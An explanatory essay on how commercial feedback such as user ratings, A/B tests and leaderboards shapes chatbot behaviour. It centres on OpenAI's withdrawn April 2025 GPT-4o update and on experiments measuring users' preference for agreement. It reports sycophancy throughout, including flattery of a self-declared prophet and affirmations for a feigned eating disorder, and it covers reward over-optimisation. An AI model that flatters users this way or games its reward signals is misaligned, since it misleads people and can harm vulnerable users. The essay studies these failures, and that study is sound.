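# How Commercial Pressure Has Shaped the Behaviour of Deployed Language Models

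## What commercial selection on a chatbot means

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI offer rivals. These companies collect extensive data on how people respond to their products, such as which answers get a thumbs-up, who returns the next day and who pays, and they use it when deciding what the next version will be like. Commercial selection means that versions or behaviours that score better on ratings, usage or sales survive and spread. It drew wide attention in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o days after release because the chatbot had begun to flatter its users. People tend to like agreement, so a company guided by what people like may end up with an agreeable product whether or not anyone there wanted one.

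### How a chatbot gets its manner

Chatbots run on large language models, which are networks with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train the network to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This stage is called pre-training, and the resulting base model can continue almost any document in almost any voice. When given a question, it may produce an answer or five more questions, since both patterns occur in text.

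A chatbot's manner comes from how developers train the base model further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these later steps for ChatGPT. Staff first train the base model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores the responses, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal matters as much as the choice of signals. If OpenAI raised the weight on whether users like an answer and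 left the others unchanged, the model would shift toward what users like, even if its answers became somewhat less correct.

When the scores come from human preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It trains a model toward responses that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. The preference model is used because people could not read and rate every response that training produces.

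A company can also change a chatbot's manner without changing its parameters, by placing a block of instructions called a system prompt before the user's conversation. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) quotes the system prompt for ChatGPT's former optional "Nerdy" personality, which described the chatbot as "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human".

Companies repeat much of this work while a product is on sale. In the year to May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing the product's name. The updates focused on personality and helpfulness, and each combined many small training changes that staff had often tested separately.

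A disposition is a stable tendency in how a model behaves, such as agreeing, flattering or pushing back. A model that abandons a correct sum nine times in ten when the user replies "are you sure?" has a disposition to give way. A persona is the recognisable character a chatbot presents through its tone, warmth and manner. A chatbot that greets people by first name and jokes about the weather has a chummy persona. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear, by agreement, validation or praise, at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A chatbot is sycophantic if, for example, a woman says she will put her savings into a café on a road with no passers-by and it calls the plan bold and inspiring. Persona is a poor guide to sycophancy, because a chummy chatbot could have warned her about the road and a curt one could have approved the plan. Sycophancy also doesn't have to sound like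 praise. OpenAI's description of the problem included answers that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger or urged them to act on impulse.

### Where customers' reactions enter

Commercial feedback can affect a chatbot's behaviour at four points, the most direct being the reward signal. If a company turns thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks into a score and trains the model on it, the clicks change its parameters.

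User feedback also affects which candidate version a company releases. The standard tool is the A/B test, which gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares their ratings and usage. At OpenAI in 2025, this came after staff had run automated evaluations, checked safety and done what they called "vibe checks", in which experienced colleagues talk to the model and judge how it feels to use. The company then gave the candidate to a small number of users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. An A/B test can only choose among versions staff have already built, so if every candidate is equally agreeable, the test can't make the product more or less agreeable.

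Public rankings are a third route. On a typical leaderboard site, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site combines the votes into a ranking. The ranking has an effect only when someone acts on it, as when a developer tunes a model to climb it, a manager uses it to choose which model to launch, or a buyer starts at the top of the list.

Finally, customers choose among products, and they can cancel, switch, or never sign up. A product that gains users brings in money for further development, and competitors copy it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), the main source for the evolutionary view of this process, illustrates it with web browsers. Chrome won users with new features, people abandoned Internet Explorer as it became slow and incompatible with many sites, and Microsoft eventually built its replacement on the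 same technology as Chrome.

Commercial selection happens within a company when it uses rewards and A/B tests to choose among its own candidate models or training signals by commercial metrics. It happens between companies when customers switch among rival products, so that some grow and others decline. Leaderboards influence both. The two kinds of selection can conflict. For example, a company might train on thumbs-up data and get a more flattering model, then lose business customers who want their errors caught. A company can stop using a reward signal on its own, but it can't control what customers do or how rivals respond. Market share is also an imprecise measure of whether customers like a chatbot's behaviour, since products also gain customers through price, habit and distribution. Hendrycks's own example shows this, because Microsoft had for years prevented users from removing Internet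 Explorer.

### What makes it selection

The word "selection" comes from biology, and it brings conditions with it. Hendrycks takes his from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. There must be variation, so that versions differ in the trait. The trait must carry over to later versions. And success must depend on it, so that versions with more of the trait spread further than versions with less. (Hendrycks calls the carry-over condition "retention", a word that in the chatbot business means the share of users who come back within a day, a week or a month.)

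Chatbots can meet all of these conditions. Developers try many candidates. They start new versions from old ones, and even when they train from scratch they reuse datasets and training methods. The condition on success is the hard one to establish. If a new version is both faster and more flattering, and users prefer it for its speed, flattery spreads even though nobody selected for it.

Commercial selection can shape a chatbot even if the chatbot doesn't want anything or try to survive. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry quotes with approval the engineer Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning "operates on parameters, architectures, and training procedures". Each round of selection passes on to the next a set of numbers and a recipe for producing them.

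Selection is different from a designer's free choice. Staff at OpenAI wrote the Nerdy prompt, and a company can write such a prompt because someone there likes the idea, before any customer has reacted. Selection starts when the company keeps, drops or extends the persona because of usage figures. A workable test is to ask whether the company would have done the same thing if the ratings had come out the other way.

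Engineering mistakes are harder to distinguish from selection because both can produce the same evidence. After the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Staff traced the habit to a reward signal built to encourage that personality. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the signal gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to answers to the same problem that did not. The habit then spread to conversations without the Nerdy prompt. It also appeared in GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy option but whose fine-tuning data contained many examples that mentioned such creatures.

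The trait varied, carried over, and grew over several model generations. But the score came from the company's own idea of nerdiness, and OpenAI reports no sign that goblins won it any users. The training procedure selected for goblins, but commercial pressure did not. Anyone who finds that chatbots have become steadily more agreeable has to rule out this kind of explanation before attributing the change to the market.

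### The strong claim and a sceptical reply

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety in the United States, argues that competition among corporations and militaries will shape AI systems as natural selection shapes animals, and that "the most successful AI agents will likely have undesirable traits". This is a much larger claim than that chatbots may drift toward flattery. He reasons that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, so selection will occur. Competition then weakens designers' control over the result, in his view, because developers who build scrupulous systems lose out to those whose systems have fewer scruples. He also argues that selection tends to favour selfishness, by which he means behaviour that helps a thing propagate at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. He adds that speed makes the problem worse, because evolution depends on the number of generations and AI can pass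 through generations very quickly.

Most of Hendrycks's argument concerns future systems that deceive people and seek power, but one passage is about present-day chatbots. A product can spread because it is useful or because it only appears useful. Human raters reward answers they believe are right, so they sometimes reward mistakes, and training on their ratings "could incentivize sycophantic behavior". This was a sharp prediction, made two years before the GPT-4o update, but Hendrycks supports it with reasoning and analogy, not measurements of any deployed model.

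The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply to him in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions and that market competition often does too, but they deny that selfishness follows, because the conditions don't specify who does the selecting. They compare AI development to domestication. Breeders select dogs just as predators select gazelles, but many breeds have become meek and obedient because breeders kill aggressive animals or stop them from reproducing. Other breeders have wanted fighting dogs and bred them. In domesticated evolution, they write, "everything depends on the desires of the breeders". They also argue that competition need not erode safety. Airlines compete hard for passengers, but passengers care about crashes, regulators watch the industry, and flying has become much safer.

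This seems a good answer to the prediction of power-hungry machines, at least while people control which systems get built and released, but it is no defence against flattery. In a later essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry says that companies, regulators and consumers all press for obedient and helpful systems, to the point of sycophancy. He counts selection for engagement as breeding too, and compares it with the way tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. The harm may be real, but people with ordinary commercial motives cause it. Hendrycks and Boudry therefore largely agree on the narrow question of whether a market can breed flatterers.

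It is unsettled how well AI developers can see which traits they are selecting for. Boudry and Friederich mention Darwin's "unconscious selection", in which people keep favouring certain animals and so change the breed without planning to. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that developers judge complex AI systems by outward behaviour, and that tests of outward behaviour can miss rare failures even when humans control the selection. Boudry grants that this is probably true and carries some risk, but adds that dog breeders worked for millennia without any knowledge of genetics. He is confident partly because AI companies retrain their models when bad traits appear, but that only works for traits somebody notices. When OpenAI released the faulty GPT-4o update, none of its pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy.

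### Strength and speed

The strength of selection on a trait combines how much the trait raises win rate or retention with how much the trait then changes. Win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which people prefer the model's response.

In a hypothetical case, a company has two versions of a chatbot that differ only in how readily they agree with the user. It shows 1,000 people an answer from each, and 550 prefer the more agreeable one. The win rate is 55%, and the odds are 550 to 450, or 1.22 to 1. Leaderboards usually report an Elo score, a rating that originated in chess. The gap in Elo points is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds, or about 35 points here.

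| Win rate | Odds | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 55% | 1.22 | 35 |
| 60% | 1.50 | 70 |
| 64% | 1.78 | 100 |
| 75% | 3.00 | 191 |

Elo gaps add up, so they can be used to estimate the combined effect of repeated updates. If a company released five updates in a row and each beat its predecessor 55% of the time, the last would stand about 174 points above the starting version and should beat it in roughly 73% of comparisons. This assumes that people's preferences fall along a single scale, which may be wrong, since users can like a little more warmth but dislike a lot more. Sampling error also adds uncertainty. With 1,000 comparisons, a measured 55% win rate is compatible with a true gap of about 13 to 57 points.

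Retention can differ from the results of a side-by-side test, because someone may pick the flattering answer and still stop using the product a month later. If 40% of new users return after a week with the plain version and 41% with the agreeable one, agreeableness raises one-week retention by one percentage point.

The other part of strength, how far the trait moves, has a convenient piece of mathematics behind it. Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes in a population:

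change in average z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is how often a product agrees with false statements, and w is the factor by which its number of users grows; w̄ is the average of w, Cov is covariance and E is the average across products. The covariance term measures users moving toward products that already agree with false statements more often. The E term measures products changing while their users stay put. For chatbots, the two terms roughly correspond to selection between companies and change within them.

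Suppose two chatbots have equal numbers of users. Chatbot A agrees with false statements 60% of the time and chatbot B 40%, so the average rate across users is 50%. Over three months, A's user base grows by a tenth and B's shrinks by a tenth. Even this large shift raises the average by only one point. If B's owners, worried about losing more users, then retrain it to agree 50% of the time, the average rises another 4.5 points. Much of the market's effect on behaviour may therefore come from companies reacting to the threat of losing customers, before many customers have left.

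Speed is the time from feedback to changed behaviour, and it depends on the route. A company can edit a system prompt in hours. A change to a reward signal has to wait for the next round of training and testing, which at OpenAI's pace in 2024 and 2025 meant weeks or a few months. Shifts in market share can take years, and for browsers they took decades. Removing a trait may be slower than acquiring one. OpenAI saw its goblin problem clearly in November 2025 and retired the Nerdy personality the following March, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. The company had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, telling the finished model to leave the creatures out.

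## The case record: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. By the following Tuesday the company had withdrawn it, after users had posted its gushing replies online as jokes. Four accounts make up most of the record. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. In November, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructed the episode for the New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. In December, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025)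 added for the Wall Street Journal what people who had worked on GPT-4o remembered of its earlier training. All of this comes from the company or its insiders, and none of it includes test results that an outsider could check.

### How the update won

Nick Turley, who joined OpenAI in 2022 to help develop products that make money, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm, which it later bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. The decision was controversial. Until then staff had cared about whether a demonstration impressed people, and Turley recalled colleagues asking why it would matter if anyone used the product. By April 2025, when he was overseeing the GPT-4o update, the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, defends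 the measure by saying that people return to something useful. That is often true, but people may also return to something that praises them, and the retention rate would look the same in either case.

For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. They gave the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety to some users in an A/B test. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily, though OpenAI has not published its win rate or retention figures.

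The intelligence and safety tests came first, so users' reactions decided only which of several competent candidates did best. None of those tests measured flattery, so they would not have removed a candidate for being too flattering, and the A/B test may have favoured it for its flattery.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also checked HH by talking to it. The team reported that HH felt off, was too eager to keep conversations going, and validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy.

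OpenAI describes this stage more mildly. It says that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Some testers worried more about a change in tone and style, and some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to the Times, the testers had already named the problem. In both accounts, managers knew of the favourable user data and the testers' objection when they launched the update. OpenAI says it launched because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model".

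### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI's public announcement did not mention the disagreement. Its *Model Release Notes* for 25 April list better problem-solving in science and mathematics, better choices about which memories to save, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the update had improved both intelligence and personality. Within a day or so, he also conceded that the model "glazes too much" (glazing is slang for gushing flattery) and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

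Users were already collecting examples. Fortune reported that when one user claimed to feel like a god and a prophet, ChatGPT called this "incredibly powerful". VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes a joke business plan to sell excrement on a stick, which ChatGPT praised as genius and worth a $30,000 investment. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that when a user complained about the flattery, ChatGPT replied that calling it out meant the user was "operating at a higher level of self-awareness than most". Another user, pretending to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and got them. People posted these exchanges because they were striking, so they don't show how often the model behaved this way.

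The dates, from OpenAI's posts and release notes, are as follows.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 March | OpenAI releases the previous GPT-4o update |
| Thursday 24 April | Rollout of HH begins |
| Friday 25 April | HH reaches all users |
| 26 and 27 April | Staff monitor early usage and user feedback |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changes the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
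| Monday 28 April | Full rollback begins and takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI announces the reversal and publishes its first explanation |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes the longer post-mortem |

The backlash is odd given how well the version had done with test users. OpenAI first said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users may, for example, enjoy a compliment at first and tire of repeated ones. This can't be the whole answer, because the complaints began almost at once and HH's test users had also been more likely to return each day. The test users may simply have differed from the people who complained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that it was OpenAI's "most vocal users" who hated the update, and people who post screenshots on X are not a random sample of ChatGPT's customers.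 VentureBeat reported that Joanne Jang, then head of Model Behavior, said in a public question-and-answer session that some users had liked the outgoing, emoji-filled personality. None of the four accounts mentions a fall in usage. Public embarrassment seems to have forced the reversal, and quite possibly the usage figures alone never would have.

### OpenAI's diagnosis

The update combined several changes, including new ways to use user feedback, changes to memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, which sometimes favoured agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Adding a reward signal dilutes the existing ones even if their weights stay the same. OpenAI adds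 that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it has no evidence of a general effect.

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), Lambert, who writes about how developers train language models, plausibly infers that OpenAI built a model to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up, then rewarded GPT-4o for answers with high predicted approval. In his view, reinforcement learning with several rewards always increases the simplest one. Praise is easier to produce than a correct proof, so a model rewarded for both can raise its score fastest by praising. Researchers call this over-optimisation, meaning that the score keeps rising after the quality it stands for has stopped improving.

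The problem is worse because of who provides the ratings. Lambert suspects that people press thumbs-down out of frustration but wonders who regularly presses thumbs-up. He also cites AI researcher John Schulman's remark that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Thumbs ratings always come from the person who wrote the prompt, so someone who asks ChatGPT whether her café will succeed also grades its answer.

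OpenAI had trained models on users' approval before it added the thumbs signal. Schechner and colleagues report that ChatGPT showed people pairs of responses millions of times a day, and that OpenAI turned their choices into a training signal known internally as LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions of GPT-4o that engineers had trained heavily on such signals improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, but people on a public ranking site liked them far more than OpenAI had expected. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

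If that is right, the April update strengthened a pressure that had been acting on GPT-4o since before its launch. OpenAI does not say what the primary reward signal measured. If that signal was itself a model of people's preferences, it may also have rewarded flattery, though less than the thumbs data did.

OpenAI calls its diagnosis an "early assessment", in which each change "may have played a part". The Times's account is firmer, reporting that teams examined what went into HH and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Neither account gives the weights or describes the test that would settle the matter, which is to retrain HH without the thumbs signal and compare the two versions. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes John Pressman's complaint that outsiders could not tell from OpenAI's explanation whether this was a deployment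 blunder or a much deeper failure. Mowshowitz agrees about the training, but he thinks OpenAI disclosed enough about the launch to condemn the process.

The missing test for sycophancy is a large part of his case. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI was also researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of its pre-launch checks. Anthropic, by contrast, had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

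### Which version came back

OpenAI's first post describes the restored model only as an earlier version "with more balanced behavior". Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, the late March update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* instead names gpt-4o-2024-11-20, the November 2024 version.

The evidence favours GG. According to OpenAI's release notes, the company reverted "the most recent update", and the GPT-4o update listed before the April one dates from 27 March. The post-mortem also refers to "the previous GPT‑4o version". Going back to November would have undone the January update, which extended the model's training data from November 2023 to June 2024, and OpenAI doesn't mention losing that. The newsletter's error may come from how OpenAI names its versions. On 27 March the company had not yet given the new version a dated name for developers, so the November version was probably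 the latest earlier one that had such a name.

Altman did not think GG was balanced. In a post on 27 April he wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which were GG and HH, had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to the Times, OpenAI restored GG anyway because it had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company did not want to lose.

It is harder to establish how sycophantic GG was. In March, Altman and other leaders began to receive puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. GG was available for only the last few days of that month, so an earlier version may have produced some of those conversations. After the rollback, a reporter for CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether she was a god. It allowed for a metaphorical sense but replied that "no evidence supports that any human is an actual deity". This was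 very different from HH's reply to the self-declared prophet, but the prompts also differed and this was only one answer.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, compared GPT-4o in ChatGPT with its successor, GPT-5, and found that GPT-4o was more sycophantic and pushed back less. OpenAI's release notes list no change to GPT-4o's manner after 29 April 2025, so the audit probably tested the version restored after the April update was withdrawn. However, OpenAI had built GPT-5 to be less agreeable, so the comparison doesn't show how the restored version differed from the withdrawn one. The restored version probably flattered people less than the withdrawn one did, but still flattered them.

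On that reading, the sycophancy lasted much longer than the three and a half days Lambert gives for the episode. GG had been the default for four weeks before HH, and it was the default again until GPT-5 replaced it in August. The thumbs signal cannot explain GG's flattery, because OpenAI introduced that signal a month after releasing GG. The older training on side-by-side choices and ordinary RLHF are both possible causes, but no published test separates them.

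The decision to restore GG also suggests how flattery can survive when it comes with abilities a company wants. OpenAI wanted GG's coding and mathematics, and GG's manner came with them. A company that could easily separate the two would not face this choice, but OpenAI had to restore a default model within a day or so.

### Approval, error or overruled testers

People who followed the episode disagree about its cause. Lambert attributes it to an error in training and evaluation. He reports that a surprising number of respected people in the field believe OpenAI made the change on purpose and withdrew it only because of the reaction, but he disagrees. He writes that there is pressure to increase retention, but that for the people who train model behaviour at the leading companies it "isn't remotely on their radar". Jang also said that the flattery was unintended.

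The Times's reporting fits badly with this, since daily return by users was one of the two results in HH's favour. Both could still be true if the people who train the models seldom think about retention but the people who choose among the trained models do. That would be what Darwin called unconscious selection, and Lambert would still be right that nobody set out to build a flattering model.

The engineering error explains how a candidate as flattering as HH came to exist, but it explains less well why HH was released. Unlike ChatGPT's goblins, HH's flattery probably made it more appealing to users. If the same error had produced a trait that test users disliked, such as rudeness, HH would most likely have lost the A/B test and never been released.

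OpenAI can also catch faults quickly when it monitors for them. According to its release notes, in June 2025 it withdrew an update to o4-mini, a smaller model, less than a week after release because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. OpenAI had no such monitoring for flattery, and the figures that staff did watch made the more flattering model look like an improvement.

Mowshowitz puts most weight on the managers' decision to launch HH over the objections of expert testers. He would give those testers something close to a veto, so that if they sense a problem, the company must at least find out what it is before launching. But users' approval also decided the outcome when the managers overruled the testers, because OpenAI would have had no stated reason to launch HH if the A/B test had gone against it. A veto would have stopped HH however much the test users liked it, so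 a company's own procedures can considerably weaken selection by approval.

OpenAI adopted part of this remedy. It promised to treat personality and behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results look good, to add sycophancy tests, and to consider an early trial with volunteers. Its first post also promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", which may be a better measure than clicks but still measures what users like. OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs data as a reward. Emmett Shear, OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, thinks the problem is the user signal itself. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that a model optimised for user metrics will learn to manipulate people, while one optimised for an accuracy score may at worst cheat on a test.

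Shear's warning goes further than this case supports. GPT-4o had learned from users' choices for a long time before HH without provoking a public outcry. The weight given to those choices in training and the strength of whatever counteracts them clearly matter, and a company can adjust both. But OpenAI did not know it had the balance wrong until millions of people were using the model.

### How strong and how fast

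Without HH's win rate or retention figures, the episode shows the direction of selection but not its size. A company as large as OpenAI can detect very small advantages. Suppose 40% of users return the next day and OpenAI gives each version to one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users at the time. Each group would contain 500,000 people, and the standard error of the difference in return rates would be √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 500,000), or about 0.1 percentage points. The test would reliably detect a gap of about 0.3 points, so HH's lead might have been three returning users per thousand or fifty.

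The record contains only one description of the size of the effect on usage, and it covers user signals in general. A person who worked on GPT-4o told Schechner and colleagues that training on these signals had produced "a 'wow' bump" in daily active users, as opposed to a small but statistically significant one. That suggests a large effect, but it is one anonymous recollection and gives no figure.

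Even an exact figure for HH would not isolate the effect of flattery, because users may also have preferred its fresher data, changes to memory or better problem-solving. For that, OpenAI would have needed two candidates that differed only in how much they flattered people. The record gives clearer evidence of how much a single update can change a model's disposition. The components of this update had not looked harmful when tested separately, but together they changed ChatGPT so much that members of the public were remarking on it within two days.

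The case also shows roughly how quickly a deployed model's behaviour can change. OpenAI's release notes list GPT-4o updates on 12 August, 3 September and 20 November 2024, and on 29 January, 27 March and 25 April 2025. The gaps range from 22 to 78 days, and HH followed GG by 29. Selection within the company could therefore change GPT-4o's manner every month or two. OpenAI corrected the flattery that caused the scandal faster than that. Staff took about two days to recognise the problem, a few hours to change the prompt and another day to restore GG. Correcting whatever flattery remained in GG took more than three months.

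It is risky to generalise from this case, since HH is known only because it failed so visibly. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, said the update caused a fuss because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". A model that flattered users more subtly would have drawn fewer complaints and might have had the same A/B result. The update of 12 August 2024 was the kind of change that could hide such flattery. OpenAI said at the time that users tended to prefer the new version in its experiments, and that the company could not yet specify exactly how the responses differed.

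## Experiments on what users prefer

OpenAI's A/B test of HH could not isolate the effect of flattery. Outside experiments come closer, because researchers can vary how much a chatbot takes the user's side without changing the rest of its behaviour. Two large experiments seem to contradict each other. A team from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon found that people preferred a chatbot that took their side, while two economists at Carnegie Mellon found that people very slightly preferred one that took their side less.

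### Ratings collected for training

The oldest evidence comes from ratings that a company had already gathered for training. Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer of each pair. GPT-4 compared the two answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's own beliefs. The researchers then fitted a model that predicts the crowdworker's choice from these features:

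p(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they have the same amount. Each α is the weight of that feature, and the logistic function σ turns the weighted sum into the probability that A is preferred. If the answers are equal on every feature, the probability is 50%. A single feature with a weight of 0.24 raises it to 56% when A has more of it, and no feature had a much larger effect. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

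A 56% win rate corresponds to about 42 Elo points. That is a modest advantage in a single comparison, but training repeats the comparison many thousands of times, using a preference model in place of people. Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, its 2023 chatbot. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. The preference model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the error, it usually scored higher than the agreeable answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

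These figures overstate what happens in ordinary use, because the agreeable answers were the best of 4,096 attempts at persuasion. Five human judges compared each pair of the same kind, and they mostly preferred the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. But the judges did not hold the mistaken belief and could not look anything up. This part of the work therefore measures how easily a good argument for something false misleads someone who does not already believe it, and gives little evidence about whether people enjoy being agreed with.

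Optimizing for a preference model's scores had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to slant its feedback toward the user's opinion of an argument and to repeat a user's mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the preference model from that training to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

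Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) later reanalysed the Anthropic data in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. Because agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy, they had a language model grade both whether each user's claim was sound and how far each answer endorsed it. They did the same for votes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard site, and for Community Alignment, a set of choices by annotators in five countries.

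| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Share won by the more agreeable answer, ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues find that the more agreeable answer won more often than the less agreeable one by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and call the preference weak. It is weak over all pairs, but much of the weakness comes from ties, and a training procedure learns from the pairs that differ. Among those, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in two of the datasets, a lead of roughly 60 Elo points. Some of that lead may come from other qualities, since the more agreeable answer may also have been longer or better informed, and in Chatbot Arena the two answers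 usually come from different models.

They also report that the preference is concentrated where agreement is appropriate, which would make it much less worrying, but their results only partly support this. When the user made a sound factual claim, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. But the largest gap in their main breakdown, 23.4 points, was for moral and interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena that the grader judged to be wrong. For the same kind of claim, the gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and slightly negative in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, whereas HH-RLHF's crowdworkers only imagined having written the request. If that difference explains the numbers, people are most tempted by agreement with their own claims about right and wrong.

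### Advice about personal quarrels

The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments on that situation, and the version published in *Science* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) added a third. The three experiments had 2,405 participants in total, all in the United States, and the team registered its analysis plans in advance.

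In two of the experiments, people read one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum where posters ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged each poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants imagined being the poster and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the other experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own, such as having excluded someone, and discussed it with a GPT-4o chatbot for eight rounds. The system prompt instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" for half the participants, and as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" for the other half.

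Participants then answered on seven-point scales. The table gives the estimated difference that the sycophantic version made.

| Experiment | People | Quality of the response | Likelihood of using it again | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written dilemma, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +0.64 | +0.83 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Written dilemma, reply credited to a human or an AI | 801 | +0.90 | +0.96 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
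| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +0.46 | +0.61 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

All of these differences are statistically significant. In the live chat, for instance, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in quality ratings is 0.27 to 0.66. Participants also trusted the sycophantic version more, by 6 to 9% on most measures, and often described it as objective or fair. When Cheng and colleagues asked people to write to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had used the disapproving version apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the rest.

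A warm, chatty tone did not significantly change how people rated the quality of the replies, their intention to return, or how strongly they felt they were in the right. This is good evidence that a company could change a chatbot's persona without changing its sycophancy or most of the reward for it.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because the behaviour that does harm also brings people back. Their experiments support the claim about users, but they acknowledge an important limitation, which is that they had no neutral version for comparison. When they tried writing neutral replies, readers often took them as approval. The results therefore don't show whether participants were rewarding the chatbot that backed them or marking down the one instructed to find them morally unacceptable. The difference of half a point on a seven-point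 scale also seems small given that instruction, and many people evidently rated the disapproving chatbot quite highly.

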